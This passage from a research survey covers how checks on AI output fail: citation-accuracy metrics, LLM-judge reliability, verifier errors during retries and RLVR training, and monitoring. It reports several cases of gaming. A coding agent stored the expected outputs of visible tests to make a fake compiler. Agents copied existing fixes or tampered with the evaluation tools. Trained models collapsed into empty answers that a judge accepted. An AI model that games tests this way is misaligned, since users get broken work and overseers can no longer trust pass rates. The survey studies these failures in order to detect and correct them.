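citation accuracy = (1/T) Σ sₜ/uₜ

effective citations = (1/T) Σ sₜ

Here T is the number of tasks, uₜ is the number of pairs in the report on task t, and sₜ is the number of those pairs that the model judged to be supported. A report with no pairs gets an accuracy of 0.

Suppose an agent writes two reports. One has 10 citations, 9 of which support their claims, and the other has 100, of which 60 do. The agent's citation accuracy is the average of 90% and 60%, which is 75%, although only 69 of the 110 citations (63%) are supported. The agent averages 34.5 effective (supported) citations per report.

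Du and colleagues scored four research agents and a dozen models with search tools. The last column below gives the estimated total number of citations, calculated by dividing effective citations by accuracy.

| System, as of April and May 2025 | Citation accuracy | Effective citations per report | Unsupported citations per report (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 81.4% | 111.2 | 25 |
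| OpenAI Deep Research | 78.0% | 40.8 | 12 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 90.2% | 31.3 | 3 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 83.6% | 8.2 | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 93.7% | 32.5 | 2 |

Gemini's agent had by far the most effective citations, and probably the most unsupported ones too. Adding citations can raise the effective count but never lower it, while accuracy falls if a smaller share of the new citations is supported. For example, a report with 30 supported citations out of 33 has an accuracy of 91%. If the agent adds 100 more, of which 78 are supported, the effective count rises to 108 but accuracy falls to 81%. Someone collecting leads may prefer the longer report, but someone who plans to rely on it without checking would encounter 25 unsupported citations instead of 3.

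Duplicate sources can also inflate the effective count. FACT merges repeated facts only if they cite the same page, so a fact cited to three copies of the same press release counts three times.

Neither score includes statements without a citation. An agent can therefore reach high accuracy by citing a few safe facts and leaving the rest uncited, as long as each report has at least one citation. The citation integrity score in *DREAM* (2026) does penalise missing citations. The open-source agent Smolagents Open Deep Research, running on Claude Opus 4.6, scored 4.78 for citation integrity but 75.95 for coverage of key information. Its reports included most of the information a reader needed but rarely cited a source for it.

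### Working links to relevant pages that lack the claim

The most direct evidence that the early checks reveal little about support comes from Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, who scored the same citations for working links, relevance and support. They gave 14 models a web search tool and 130 research questions. A program extracted the citations and tested the links, and a language model judged relevance and support. These are seven of the models:

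| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

GPT-5.4 had a perfect score for working links but the second-lowest support score of the frontier models in the table, above only GPT-5 Mini. A buyer who compared these models by working links would learn almost nothing about whether the cited sources support the claims.

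The low support scores don't mean that half of the claims are false, because a claim also fails if the page doesn't mention it or the judge is uncertain. Some failures may also come from how the program assigns citations to sentences. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program applies it to every uncited sentence before it in the passage. If an agent writes two sentences of its own reasoning and then a fact with a source, the source has to support all three sentences.

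Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls the agent could make, from 2 to 150. With more calls, the support score fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, while the scores for links and relevance stayed above 92%. The researchers suggest that a model with more material mixes up which fact came from which page. That is plausible, but part of the decline could come from longer passages between citations, given how the program assigns sentences. The experiment covered only two models.

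These support scores are far below the 78% to 90% that FACT gave the four research agents a year earlier, even though the models are newer. The two studies used different agents, judges and rules for pairing sentences with sources, so the gap does not show that models have become worse at citing. *DRBench Pro* (2026) similarly warns that comparisons across benchmarks must allow for experimental settings, model versions and metric definitions. The newest models measured here date from early 2026, and later ones need their own measurements because models change quickly.

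### DRACO's citation score

A benchmark can also use "citation quality" to mean something other than whether a source supports the claim. *DRACO* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) grades research reports on 100 tasks, each with its own list of criteria, written by domain experts with help from a language model. An average task has 39.3 criteria, of which 4.8 concern citations, mainly whether the report cites the right primary sources. Each criterion has a weight, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault. A report's score is the sum of the weights of the criteria it meets, divided by the sum of all positive weights and limited to between 0% and 100%.

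| System | Version | Citation quality |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research with Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 64.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with search | February 2026 | 56.2% |
| Gemini Deep Research | December 2025 | 51.5% |
| OpenAI Deep Research (o3) | June 2025 | 45.8% |
| OpenAI Deep Research (o4-mini) | June 2025 | 42.5% |

A report could support every sentence and still lose points for citing a news article instead of the company's annual report, so the best score of about 65% doesn't mean that 65% of the claims had support. When the citation criteria are counted equally instead of weighted, the same system met 75.1% of them.

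Perplexity, the AI search company that made the winning system, also made the benchmark. Its team did make the tasks harder for its own product by drawing them from requests where users had seemed dissatisfied with Perplexity's answer, and by sending a task back for revision if Perplexity's system scored above 90% on it. OpenAI's agents were also the oldest in the comparison by about half a year, so the table is not a fair ranking of the companies.

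The choice of judge affects the absolute scores more than the ranking, so a score from such a benchmark is hard to interpret without knowing which judge produced it. Across all criteria, the winning system scored 70.5% with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, 75.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 50.4% with GPT-5.2. The top four systems kept their order under all three judges, but two lower-ranked systems swapped places.

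### Where a mistake enters the report

Many research systems divide the work among several agents. Searchers condense the web pages they find, researchers turn the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. A qualification or a citation can disappear at any handover. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for tracing a faulty sentence to the agent that introduced the fault.

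They first look for sentences in the final report that need a citation and whose cited sources don't support them. For each one, a language model compares the sentence with the material that the orchestrator had received. It checks for four kinds of error:

| Error | What happened |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | The agent's input does not fully support the sentence |
| Reliance on uncited input | The input supports the sentence, but only with parts that had no citation |
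| Uncited output | The input had citations, and the agent dropped them all |
| Insufficient citations | The agent kept some of the necessary citations but not all |

If the orchestrator made none of these errors, the procedure moves back to the agent that wrote the relevant input and repeats the comparison. It continues until it finds an error or reaches an original web page.

Hirsch and colleagues applied this to three open-source systems on 20 questions from DeepResearch Bench. They also measured citation recall, the share of sentences needing a citation that are supported by the sources they cite. Unlike FACT's accuracy, citation recall counts a missing citation as a failure.

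| System | Citation recall | Errors traced to the orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% |

The 84.7% figure for AI-Q is weaker evidence against the orchestrator than it seems. In separate samples of each agent's sentences, 30.9% of the orchestrator's contained an error, compared with 70.8% of the researcher agent's. Not everything in the notes reaches the report, and the procedure behind the 84.7% figure checks the orchestrator first and stops at the first error it finds.

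In the drug example, suppose the searcher's summary is complete, the researcher's note omits that the result was not significant, and the orchestrator then drops the subgroup. The procedure would attribute the error to the orchestrator without checking the note. Fixing only the orchestrator would produce the sentence "Symptoms fell by 12% in a subgroup of 40 patients", which still omits that the result was not significant.

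About 31% of AI-Q's errors were hallucinations. In most of the others, the information was in the agent's input, but the sentence lacked the citations it needed. A developer can fix these sentences by adding the missing citations, but hallucinated sentences need new research or removal. MS-Agent sometimes cited the ID of an internal note instead of a web page, which would pass a check that only looks for a citation marker.

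TrajectoryKit runs every agent on gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, and 95% of its errors were hallucinations. When Hirsch and colleagues read the reports, they repeatedly found an invented, precise statistic attached to a source that didn't contain it. The sources were real, because the procedure had already removed citations to pages that the system never retrieved. Readers probably trust a precise number with a working link more than a vague claim without a link.

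Two small changes seemed to improve AI-Q's citations on a set of 50 questions. One gave the orchestrator short extracts from the web pages instead of the researcher's notes, and the other added an instruction to its prompt not to use information without a citation. Each raised citation recall from 64.5% to about 70%. The share of appropriate citations rose from 87.6% to 94.1% with the extracts and to 91.0% with the instruction. The standard errors on recall are three to four percentage points, so a gain of five points is encouraging but could partly be chance.

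### How far to trust the judge

All these support scores depend on a language model's reading of the source. Du and colleagues compared FACT's judge with human annotators on 100 pairs of statements and pages. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, matched 96% of the human "support" verdicts and 92% of the "not support" verdicts. If the annotators were right, the judge accepts 96% of supported claims and 8% of unsupported ones, which gives a β/α of 12. A pass from this judge is much stronger evidence than a pass from the reference-free SQL checks, whose measured ratios were between 1.2 and 1.9.

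With those error rates, the judge would distort the overall scores only slightly. Gemini's measured accuracy of 81.4% would correspond to a true accuracy of about 83%. But the 92% is based on few cases. If a quarter of the 100 pairs were unsupported, the judge would have been right on 23 of 25, and two more mistakes would have doubled the share of unsupported pairs it accepted.

Agreement was lower in the tracing study, where the judge, GPT-5 mini, had to choose among six labels instead of two. It gave the same label as the human annotators on 76% of 50 sentences. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.62. Two annotators who labelled the same sentences independently reached a kappa of only 0.71 with each other before a third settled their disagreements. Some of the judge's apparent errors are therefore on sentences that careful people label differently.

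A judge can also agree with annotators on most claims and still miss errors like the one in the drug claim. If only 5 of 100 sampled claims drop a qualification from their source, a judge that accepts all 5 can still agree with the annotators on the other 95.

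## What happens when a model is selected or trained against an incomplete check

A judge that misses 5 bad claims in 100 may be good enough for grading one report. Its errors do more damage when a system keeps generating outputs until the judge approves one, or when a developer trains a model on the judge's verdicts, because both processes favour whatever the judge approves, including the bad claims it misses.

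### Retrying until something passes

Suppose a coding assistant gets 30% of its attempts right, and a test suite accepts every right attempt and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, 30 right ones and 7 wrong ones pass, so an accepted attempt has a 30/37, or 81%, chance of being right. If the system discards each rejected attempt and starts afresh, the first accepted attempt has the same 81% chance of being right whether it came on the first try or the fiftieth. Allowing more retries only makes it more likely that some attempt passes.

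On a harder task, where 2% of attempts are right, about five wrong attempts pass for every right one, so the first accepted attempt is right only 17% of the time. Stroebl and colleagues described this limit for language models in 2024. Resampling can't raise accuracy above a ceiling set by the verifier's false positives.

In a batch of easy and hard tasks, retrying lowers the share of accepted outputs that are right, because most easy tasks pass early and later acceptances come mainly from hard ones. The table assumes 100 tasks of each kind.

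| Attempts allowed per task | Tasks with an accepted output | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 32 | 17 | 66% |
| 10 | 171 | 92 | 78 | 54% |
| Unlimited | 200 | 98 | 102 | 49% |

Allowing unlimited attempts instead of ten adds about 6 right outputs and 24 wrong ones. If a wrong output harms the user as much as a right one helps, every retry on the hard tasks does more harm than good on average.

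### Training on pass or fail

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the same verdicts to change the model itself, which retrying leaves unchanged. The model writes several responses to a prompt, and a verifier gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes the responses that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. A widely used version is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO).

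If a verifier accepts 20% of wrong responses and rejects 10% of right ones, right responses earn 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.2. The difference is 0.7, where a perfect verifier would give 1. *Checking the Checkers* states the general formula:

J = 1 − share of wrong responses accepted − share of right responses rejected.

When half the responses are right, the average reward in this example is 0.55. A right response then scores 0.35 above average, compared with 0.5 under a perfect verifier, so the training signal is 70% as strong. At J = 0 the rewards are unrelated to correctness, and below 0 they push the model towards wrong answers. The formula is exact only for methods that subtract the group's average reward and make no other adjustment. GRPO usually also divides by the spread of the rewards, which changes the factor somewhat.

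J can rank checks quite differently from β/α, the ratio that measures how much evidence a pass provides. AceMath-7B-RM has a ratio of about 30 and a J of 0.59. The language-model verifier with 33.6% false positives on MATH-500 has a ratio of 2.5 and a J of 0.50. It is a much worse filter than AceMath-7B-RM, but it would be nearly as good a source of rewards if its errors were random.

Models can tolerate a lot of random error. *Checking the Checkers* reports an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions. With correct rewards it reached 75.85%. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed, although J was still 0.4 and the formula predicts only slower learning. The direction of the errors also matters more than J suggests. In Rad's code-generation experiments, models trained at J = 0.3 scored 16.0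 when most errors were wrongful rejections and 14.6 when most were wrongful acceptances, compared with 20.8 without errors.

### Errors that a model can learn to make

The formula for J assumes that a verifier's mistakes depend only on whether a response is right. A test suite that omits a requirement breaks that assumption, because it accepts the same kind of wrong program every time.

Suppose a developer trains a model to write the order-preserving `dedupe`, but every list in the tests is already in ascending order. At first, 60% of the model's programs are correct, 4% remove duplicates but sort the list, and 36% fail in other ways. The tests accept all the correct programs and also the ones that sort, which are 4 of every 40 wrong programs, so J is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. A J that high predicts fast learning, and the model does quickly stop writing programs that fail the tests.

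Sorting programs earn the same reward as correct ones. If the two kinds keep their proportions, the trained model writes 94% correct programs, up from 60%, and 6% sorting programs. But every wrong program it writes now passes, so J has dropped from 0.9 to 0 even though the tests haven't changed.

Training against a flawed verifier can also increase the proportion of errors. *Checking the Checkers* summarises experiments in which Egashira and colleagues built deliberate flaws into the verifier for a set of arithmetic tasks. When the verifier accepted any response containing a certain word, the model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean verifier. When a certain opening phrase triggered acceptance, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause this harm, because it gave too little advantage. The damage depended on that advantage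 multiplied by how often the model produced the trigger before training.

Models can also learn to exploit flaws that nobody planted. In one experiment that used a language-model judge's verdicts for training, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed within about 170 training steps, mostly into empty responses that the judge accepted. But an incomplete check doesn't always cause collapse. In Zhang's experiment with unit tests that accepted wrong programs, the false passes inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, while accuracy on held-out tests changed by only 0.20.

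### When reward rises and correctness falls

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) derive mathematically when training favours wrong responses that the verifier accepts. They assume that the verifier never changes and never rejects a correct response. They also replace the small, noisy steps of real training with a smooth path that always follows the steepest increase in average reward.

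Let p be the share of responses that the verifier accepts and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The share of all responses that are right is then p(1 − q). Writing ṗ and q̇ for the rates at which p and q change, the share of right responses changes at the rate (1 − q)ṗ − pq̇, so it falls exactly when

pq̇ > (1 − q)ṗ.

The right-hand side is the gain from more responses passing, and the left-hand side is the loss from more of the passing responses being wrong. For example, if the verifier accepts 60% of responses and a fifth of those are wrong, 48% of all responses are right. If acceptance then rises to 70% and 30% of the accepted responses are wrong, 49% of all responses are right, a slight improvement. If 35% of them are wrong instead, only 45.5% of all responses are right, so the model has become worse even though its reward went up.

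Whether q grows depends on three groups of responses: right ones (G), accepted errors (H) and rejected ones (N). For each group, let s be the direction in which a change to the model's parameters raises the logarithm of that group's probability fastest. Moya and colleagues show that the log odds of an accepted response being wrong, log(q/(1 − q)), change at the rate

p(1 − p) × [(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖²].

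They call the second term in the brackets hack bias. Accepted errors contribute to the reward in proportion to their share, so they pull training in their own direction by the same proportion. Hack bias is never negative, and with the directions held fixed it grows with q, which makes a feedback loop possible.

The first term, correctness-to-hack leakage, can help or hurt. It is positive when the change that favours right responses over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over right responses. Suppose right versions of `dedupe` tend to be shorter than rejected ones, and the one-line sorting version is shorter still. Training that favours short versions would then favour the sorting version most of all. If right versions instead differ from rejected ones by keeping a record of the numbers already seen, which the sorting version doesn't do, training that favours this feature would work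 against the sorting version.

The researchers tested this in a small simulated problem where they knew which responses were right. The verifier initially accepted two thirds of responses. The table gives both terms' starting values, calculated from the experiment's settings, for three shares of accepted errors.

| Accepted responses that are wrong at the start | Hack bias | Leakage | Sum | Share of right responses during training |
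|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 | −1 | −0.6 | Rises |
| 30% | 1.2 | −1 | +0.2 | Rises, then falls |
| 50% | 2.0 | −1 | +1.0 | Falls |

With these settings, the errors initially become more common if they make up more than 25% of accepted responses. That threshold is specific to this simulation. When the researchers kept the errors' starting share at 30% and changed only the features of the rejected responses, correctness fell early in one version and never fell in another. A developer therefore can't predict the outcome from the verifier's error rate alone, even under these simplified conditions.

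### Why training records can't reveal accepted errors

Moya and colleagues prove that someone watching a training run can't be sure of noticing the problem from its logs if the logs contain only the prompts, the responses, the verifier's rewards and quantities computed from these, such as the gradients.

Their argument compares two runs that use the same verifier but define "right" differently. In the first, any order is acceptable, so every `dedupe` program that passes is right. In the second, the program must keep the original order, so the sorting programs are wrong. The verifier gives the same rewards in both runs. If the random choices are also the same, the model writes the same programs and receives the same updates, so the logs are identical. An alarm that goes off in the second run must therefore also go off in the first, where nothing is wrong.

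Knowing that some accepted responses are wrong doesn't solve the problem either. If the user in a third run wants the numbers sorted, the sorting programs are right and the order-preserving ones are wrong, but the log is the same. Any automatic correction that makes sorting rarer helps in the second run and hurts in the third. So no correction based only on the log can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct responses.

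Some popular remedies are therefore not guaranteed to work. One penalises the model for drifting too far from the original, which limits how much it changes but doesn't determine whether the change is for the better. Another penalises steep reward gradients. In the simulation, a strong version of this penalty reduced errors for part of the run under one definition of "right" but never under the opposite definition.

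The proof applies less strongly to a monitor that understands the request. The proof treats every definition of "right" that fits the verifier as possible, but someone who reads "keep the order in which the numbers first appear" can rule out two of the three definitions above. Moya and colleagues say that knowledge of the task can remove the obstacle, but their proof rules out getting that knowledge from more of the same rewards.

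### Correcting the training with audit labels

In the analysis, the trainer learns from an audit whether an accepted response is correct. The simplest way to use these labels is to also train the model to make the audited errors less likely. But the same parameters produce both the errors and the correct responses, so this can make correct responses less likely too, as it did at first in the simulation.

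Moya and colleagues therefore calculate the direction that lowers the probability of audited errors fastest, then subtract the component that would speed up or slow down the growth in reward. The remainder leaves that growth unchanged for the moment. Since every accepted response is either right or wrong, any probability that this correction takes from the errors must go to the right responses.

Errors become rarer only if the correction is stronger than the pull from the verifier's rewards. If it stays strong enough for long enough, the share of accepted responses that are wrong obeys the bound

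q(t) ≤ e^(−λκt) q(0) + D/(4λκ) × (1 − e^(−λκt)).

Here t is training time, λ is the weight the trainer gives the correction, κ measures how effective the correction remains, and D is an upper limit on the pull towards errors. The first term shrinks to zero as training continues. The second can leave a remainder of up to D/(4λκ), so a persistent pull may prevent some errors from disappearing. A stronger correction lowers this maximum remainder.

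The guarantee holds only if the audits cover every error the model might produce and the labels are correct. In practice, a trainer could audit a random sample of the accepted responses and give more weight to each error found, for example by auditing one response in four and counting each error four times. This gives the right correction on average, but the correction from a single batch can push the model in the wrong direction.

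The researchers also tried the method on a real but very small language model, Qwen2-0.5B. The model had to replace a string of digits according to given rules, and the verifier checked only the last two digits. Every prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying it would produce a wrong answer that passed. They first trained the model on a mixture of 30% right responses, 30% accepted errors and 40% rejected responses, then ran GRPO for 20 rounds.

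| Training | Right responses on test prompts |
|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 2.2% |
| GRPO with every accepted response audited | 97.2% |
| GRPO with a quarter of accepted responses audited | 95.2% |

The verifier accepted 99.4% of the responses from the model trained with GRPO alone. Without audits, almost every response was an accepted error.

That contrast is about as large as it could be, partly because the researchers designed the task to make the shortcut easy and taught it to the model beforehand. Audits were also easy because a program can check every digit, whereas even careful reviewers couldn't tell whether many SWE-bench patches were right. The method also assumes that the verifier never rejects right work, which is unrealistic for many checks, including over-strict SWE-bench tests. If the verifier rejects some right responses, those can become less likely along with the wrong responses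 it accepts, and the method no longer guarantees more right responses overall.

### SpecBench: visible tests of features, hidden tests of combinations

A coding agent can also optimise against tests without training, by running them, reading the results and revising its code. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how far an agent departs from the specification when it does this. Its 30 tasks range from a parser for the JSON data format, with a reference program of about 1,500 lines, to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines.

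The agent gets a written specification and a set of visible tests, each of which exercises one feature. After it has finished, the researchers run hidden tests that combine the features. For a database, the visible tests might join two tables in one query and group rows in another, and a hidden test would do both in the same query. The specification already requires the combinations to work, and the reference program passes both sets. The measure is

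gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

In about 2,000 runs, the agents usually passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied much more. With Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the average gap between visible and hidden scores was 43 to 48 percentage points under each of three ways of organising the revisions.

The gap tends to grow with the size of the program. For every tenfold increase in lines of code, it grows by 27 points according to the body of the paper, or 28 according to the abstract. This figure is for the 90th percentile, the gap that only one run in ten exceeds, so it describes bad cases rather than typical ones. The relation is loose, with program size accounting for about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines.

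Models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, had smaller gaps, though even the strongest had one. All the models had almost the same visible scores, so a team that switched to a cheaper model and watched only its own tests would probably not notice a larger gap.

More revision didn't reliably close the gap between visible and hidden test scores, and the largest gaps often grew. In one run on the C compiler task, an agent first wrote a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later produced a program that stored the expected outputs of the visible tests, which passed 97% of those tests and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept this program because it had the higher visible score.

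An earlier study by the same group, included in the paper's appendix, found a similar pattern when agents tried to speed up code for graphics processors. The agents saw how fast each piece of code ran in isolation, and the researchers then measured whether it sped up the training of a whole model. The gap between success on the two measures grew from 26.4 points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100.

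Asking the agent to review its own work for signs of gaming after every apparent improvement gave mixed results. On one set of tasks, it reduced the share of tasks that improved on the visible measure without a real gain from 78.5% to 59.1%. On a second set, in algorithm design, it raised that share from 44.1% to 64.8%.

### Gaming or inability?

A gap above zero can appear without reward hacking, although Zhao and colleagues treat any such gap as reward hacking. An honest programmer of limited skill would also do worse on the hidden tests, because getting features to work in combination is harder. If each feature works properly in 90% of the situations where a program uses it, and the failures are independent, a test that needs one feature will pass 90% of the time and a test that needs three will pass only 73% of the time, a gap of 17 points.

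Several of their own results fit this explanation. Weaker models have larger gaps, and deliberate exploits were rare in the sample of programs the researchers read. Far more often, the agent had written separate code for each feature, and the pieces couldn't share information. Because of this, one database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. The paper says the agent was not deliberately hacking.

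The researchers also added tests of combinations to the visible set. If agents fail only because they lack the skill, showing them these tests shouldn't help much. On the SQL database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent seems to have lacked feedback rather than ability. The gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler task and barely changed on several others. The SQL result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a gap can also shrink when harder visible tests lower the visible score.

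A compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under continuous human supervision shows more clearly what an incomplete test suite does when nobody is gaming it. Its developers tested it against a well-known collection of more than 900 C programs, all valid. On SpecBench, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all the failures came from invalid programs that the compiler accepted when it should have rejected them. Half of the hidden tests came from the collection used during development, so the 83.3% may overstate the compiler's correctness.

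The gap between visible and hidden test scores is therefore a useful estimate of how much visible tests overstate a program's quality, but it is little help in working out why. The memorising compiler is clearly reward hacking, because its visible score rose while its hidden score fell to zero. A first attempt at a database with poorly connected features may not be, since the agent could have been improving on both scores up to that point. Both programs are broken for the user, but the agent might repair the database if given better feedback, whereas it would have to discard the compiler's memorised answers.

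### Monitoring how the model got its pass

The Qwen Team had a more deliberate form of this problem while training a coding model, Qwen-Turbo, on its GitHub tasks. The tests check only the final state of the code, so an agent can pass by looking up the existing fix and copying it instead of finding and repairing the bug itself.

The team had already removed later changes from the projects' histories and disabled network access for tasks that didn't need it. In an analysis of the model's training runs, 59.99% of all attempts passed. Attempts that tampered with the evaluation tools passed only 41.47% of the time, so tampering seemed to bring no advantage. Attempts that retrieved an existing solution passed 72.34% of the time. They made up only 4.32% of the total, but training rewards whatever passes, so retrieval could become more common.

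The monitor that the team added in *The Verification Horizon* records the agent's commands, network access, opened files and edits, and compares them with a list of suspicious patterns. A match lowers the reward. After each stretch of training, another AI agent reviews recent attempts for new shortcuts, and recurring ones go on the list. The team then compared models trained with and without the monitor on three versions of SWE-bench. The last row is the sum of the two rows above it.

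| Average over three benchmarks | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered the monitor, whether or not the tests passed | 37.76% | 1.31% |
| Passed the tests and triggered the monitor | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed the tests without triggering it | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The model trained without the monitor scores almost eight points higher on the tests, so a laboratory that looked only at the pass rate would have chosen it. In that run, the pass rate could stay high late in training while the share of passes achieved without a shortcut fell sharply.

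The main weakness of this result is that the monitor also did the scoring. If the model learned shortcuts the monitor doesn't recognise, both the 0.56% and the 60.53% in the table would look like improvements. The regular search for new patterns makes this less likely, but the team reports no independent check of the final model. An honest pass also doesn't prove that the patch is right, since the SWE-bench tests miss some errors.

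### Whether the check has to change with the model

The Qwen Team concludes that no fixed reward can remain effective as models improve, so developers must keep rebuilding their verifiers. It judges a verifier by three criteria. Scalability means that it is cheap enough to run on the amount of output that training needs. Faithfulness is how much of the user's real intention it captures. Robustness is whether its verdicts remain reliable on unusual or adversarial outputs and when a model trains against them. *The Verification Horizon* argues that the usual checks each lack one of the three:

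| Check | Scalable | Faithful | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Yes | Covers only a thin layer of the intention | Relatively |
| Language-model judge | Yes | Yes | No |
| Review by human experts | No | Yes | Yes |

"Relatively" overrates unit tests, since more than a quarter of the unmonitored model's attempts used a shortcut to pass them. The entry for language-model judges fits the team's experience with web pages. When a judge scored pages from their source code and screenshots, the model learned to raise its score by writing longer and longer code. A judge that operated the page in a browser didn't have this effect, and the model trained with it also scored higher on test tasks.

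Other evidence suggests that a check can become less effective even if nobody changes it. *Checking the Checkers* reports a verifier that correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% from a strong one. However, this compares two different generators, not one model as it trains, and the survey notes that nobody has directly measured how often a model produces new exploitable errors during training.

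These results do not show that every fixed check must eventually fail. In the simulation by Moya and colleagues, a fixed, incomplete verifier did no harm throughout the recorded run when only 10% of accepted responses were wrong at the start, and Zhang's leaky unit tests left held-out accuracy almost unchanged. A fixed check may be good enough when it accepts few wrong answers and training does little to push the model towards them. To find out, a developer would have to remeasure the check's error rates on the current model's outputs, because the rates from the start of training may no longer apply.

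## Stating what a check covers and what it leaves unchecked

A developer can't measure how often a check is wrong until somebody writes down what it should decide. Fu and colleagues propose that every check come with a statement of what it verifies, what it can't verify and how much confidence its verdict deserves. An accepted output would carry a record of the checks that ran, the parts that no test reached and the remaining risks. Their survey doesn't test the idea, but trying it would take little work because the record can be a short table.

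### A scope table for a small pipeline

Suppose the shop asks an AI system whether free delivery has raised its sales. The system writes an SQL query for the value of each month's orders, a script that compares the months before and after the change, and a report that compares the result with published studies.

| Requirement | Evidence | Deciding check | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query runs | The query and the shop's database | Execution | Decided |
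| The query counts an order once, however many parcels it had | Results on three small databases with known totals | Comparison with those totals | Partly decided |
| The query leaves out test orders | The finance department's definition of a sale | None | Unchecked |
| The script left the order data unchanged | The database before and after the run | Comparison of the two | Decided |
| The script calculates the change correctly | Its output for ten sets of monthly totals | Unit tests | Partly decided |
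| Every figure from the script appears in the report | The script's output and the report | Text search | Decided |
| Each cited study supports its claim | The text of the studies | Language-model judge | Partly decided |
| The report doesn't omit studies that found no effect | Studies that the report doesn't cite | None | Unchecked |
| Free delivery caused the change in sales | Sales to similar customers who still paid for delivery | None | Unchecked |

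All six checks can pass without anyone checking the last row, which is what the shop wanted to know. The table also shows what would help check the rest. The finance department could supply its definition in an afternoon, but checking the last row requires a comparison group that may not exist.

"Partly decided" is useful only if the table also gives the limits, such as the three databases or the judge's error rate. The requirement column can also omit a limit by naming a broader requirement than the program checks. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a system in which an AI agent retries until an automated check accepts its work. One of the system's checks reduces "the prose is readable" to an average of at most 25 words per sentence. A table that marked readability as decided would mislead, because the program decides only whether the average sentence length is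 within that limit.

### Listing the evidence before writing the check

Besides the audit of official verifiers described earlier, *Veritas* presents a system of the same name that writes new verifiers. A language model receives a task, along with its files or database in their initial state, and writes a program to judge later attempts. It does not receive a reference solution, the official tests or any attempts.

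The instructions begin with a list of the evidence that the finished verifier will receive. On τ²-bench, where AI agents handle customer-service requests, the list contains the conversation, the database before it and the database after it. Three rules follow:

- Every check must rest on evidence in the list.
- The verifier may not use anything else, including solutions that the model remembers.
- If no evidence in the list can show whether an attempt meets a requirement, the model should declare the requirement unchecked rather than invent a test for it.

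When the two databases can show whether a requirement was met, the verifier must rely on them rather than on the conversation, because an agent can say it has cancelled a booking without cancelling it. In one banking task, the agent must verify a customer's identity and record that it did. The researchers took a correct run and removed the recording step. A verifier written without Veritas's instructions still accepted the run, because the agent had asked for identity details and the customer had given her date of birth. The Veritas verifier rejected the run because the database had no new record, and the official verifier rejected it too.

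Bhardwaj and colleagues call a check self-attested if the party being judged controls the value being checked. They found the same fault in a test of their own installer. The test ran against a stand-in that always reported success, so it couldn't reveal that many real systems refuse the installation.

A task from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for agents that work at a command line, shows a drawback of the rule about unchecked requirements. The agent must predict which positions in six protein sequences have an unnamed feature. Verifiers from two other systems worked out their own answers and rejected the reference solution because it differed. Veritas's verifiers checked only the file's format and whether each predicted position held the right amino acid. They agreed with the official verdict on all seven attempts, but the six wrong attempts had missing or damaged answer files. A correctly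 formatted file that listed the wrong positions would probably pass if each position held the right amino acid.

Anyone who relied on that pass would need to know that nobody had checked the prediction itself. Veritas's verifiers return only pass, fail or no verdict. The prompt instructs the model to skip requirements that the evidence can't show and "handle them honestly", but it doesn't require a list of them. An earlier version required the model to record the evidence for each check and the requirements that no evidence could show. The researchers found these records informative but stopped enforcing them because enforcement didn't improve agreement with the official verdicts enough. However, a list of unchecked requirements can help a reader even if it changes no verdict.

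### How often Veritas agrees with official verdicts

The researchers compared the generated verifiers with the benchmarks' official ones, after excluding official verdicts that they had found to be wrong. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, as the study that traced citation errors did:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

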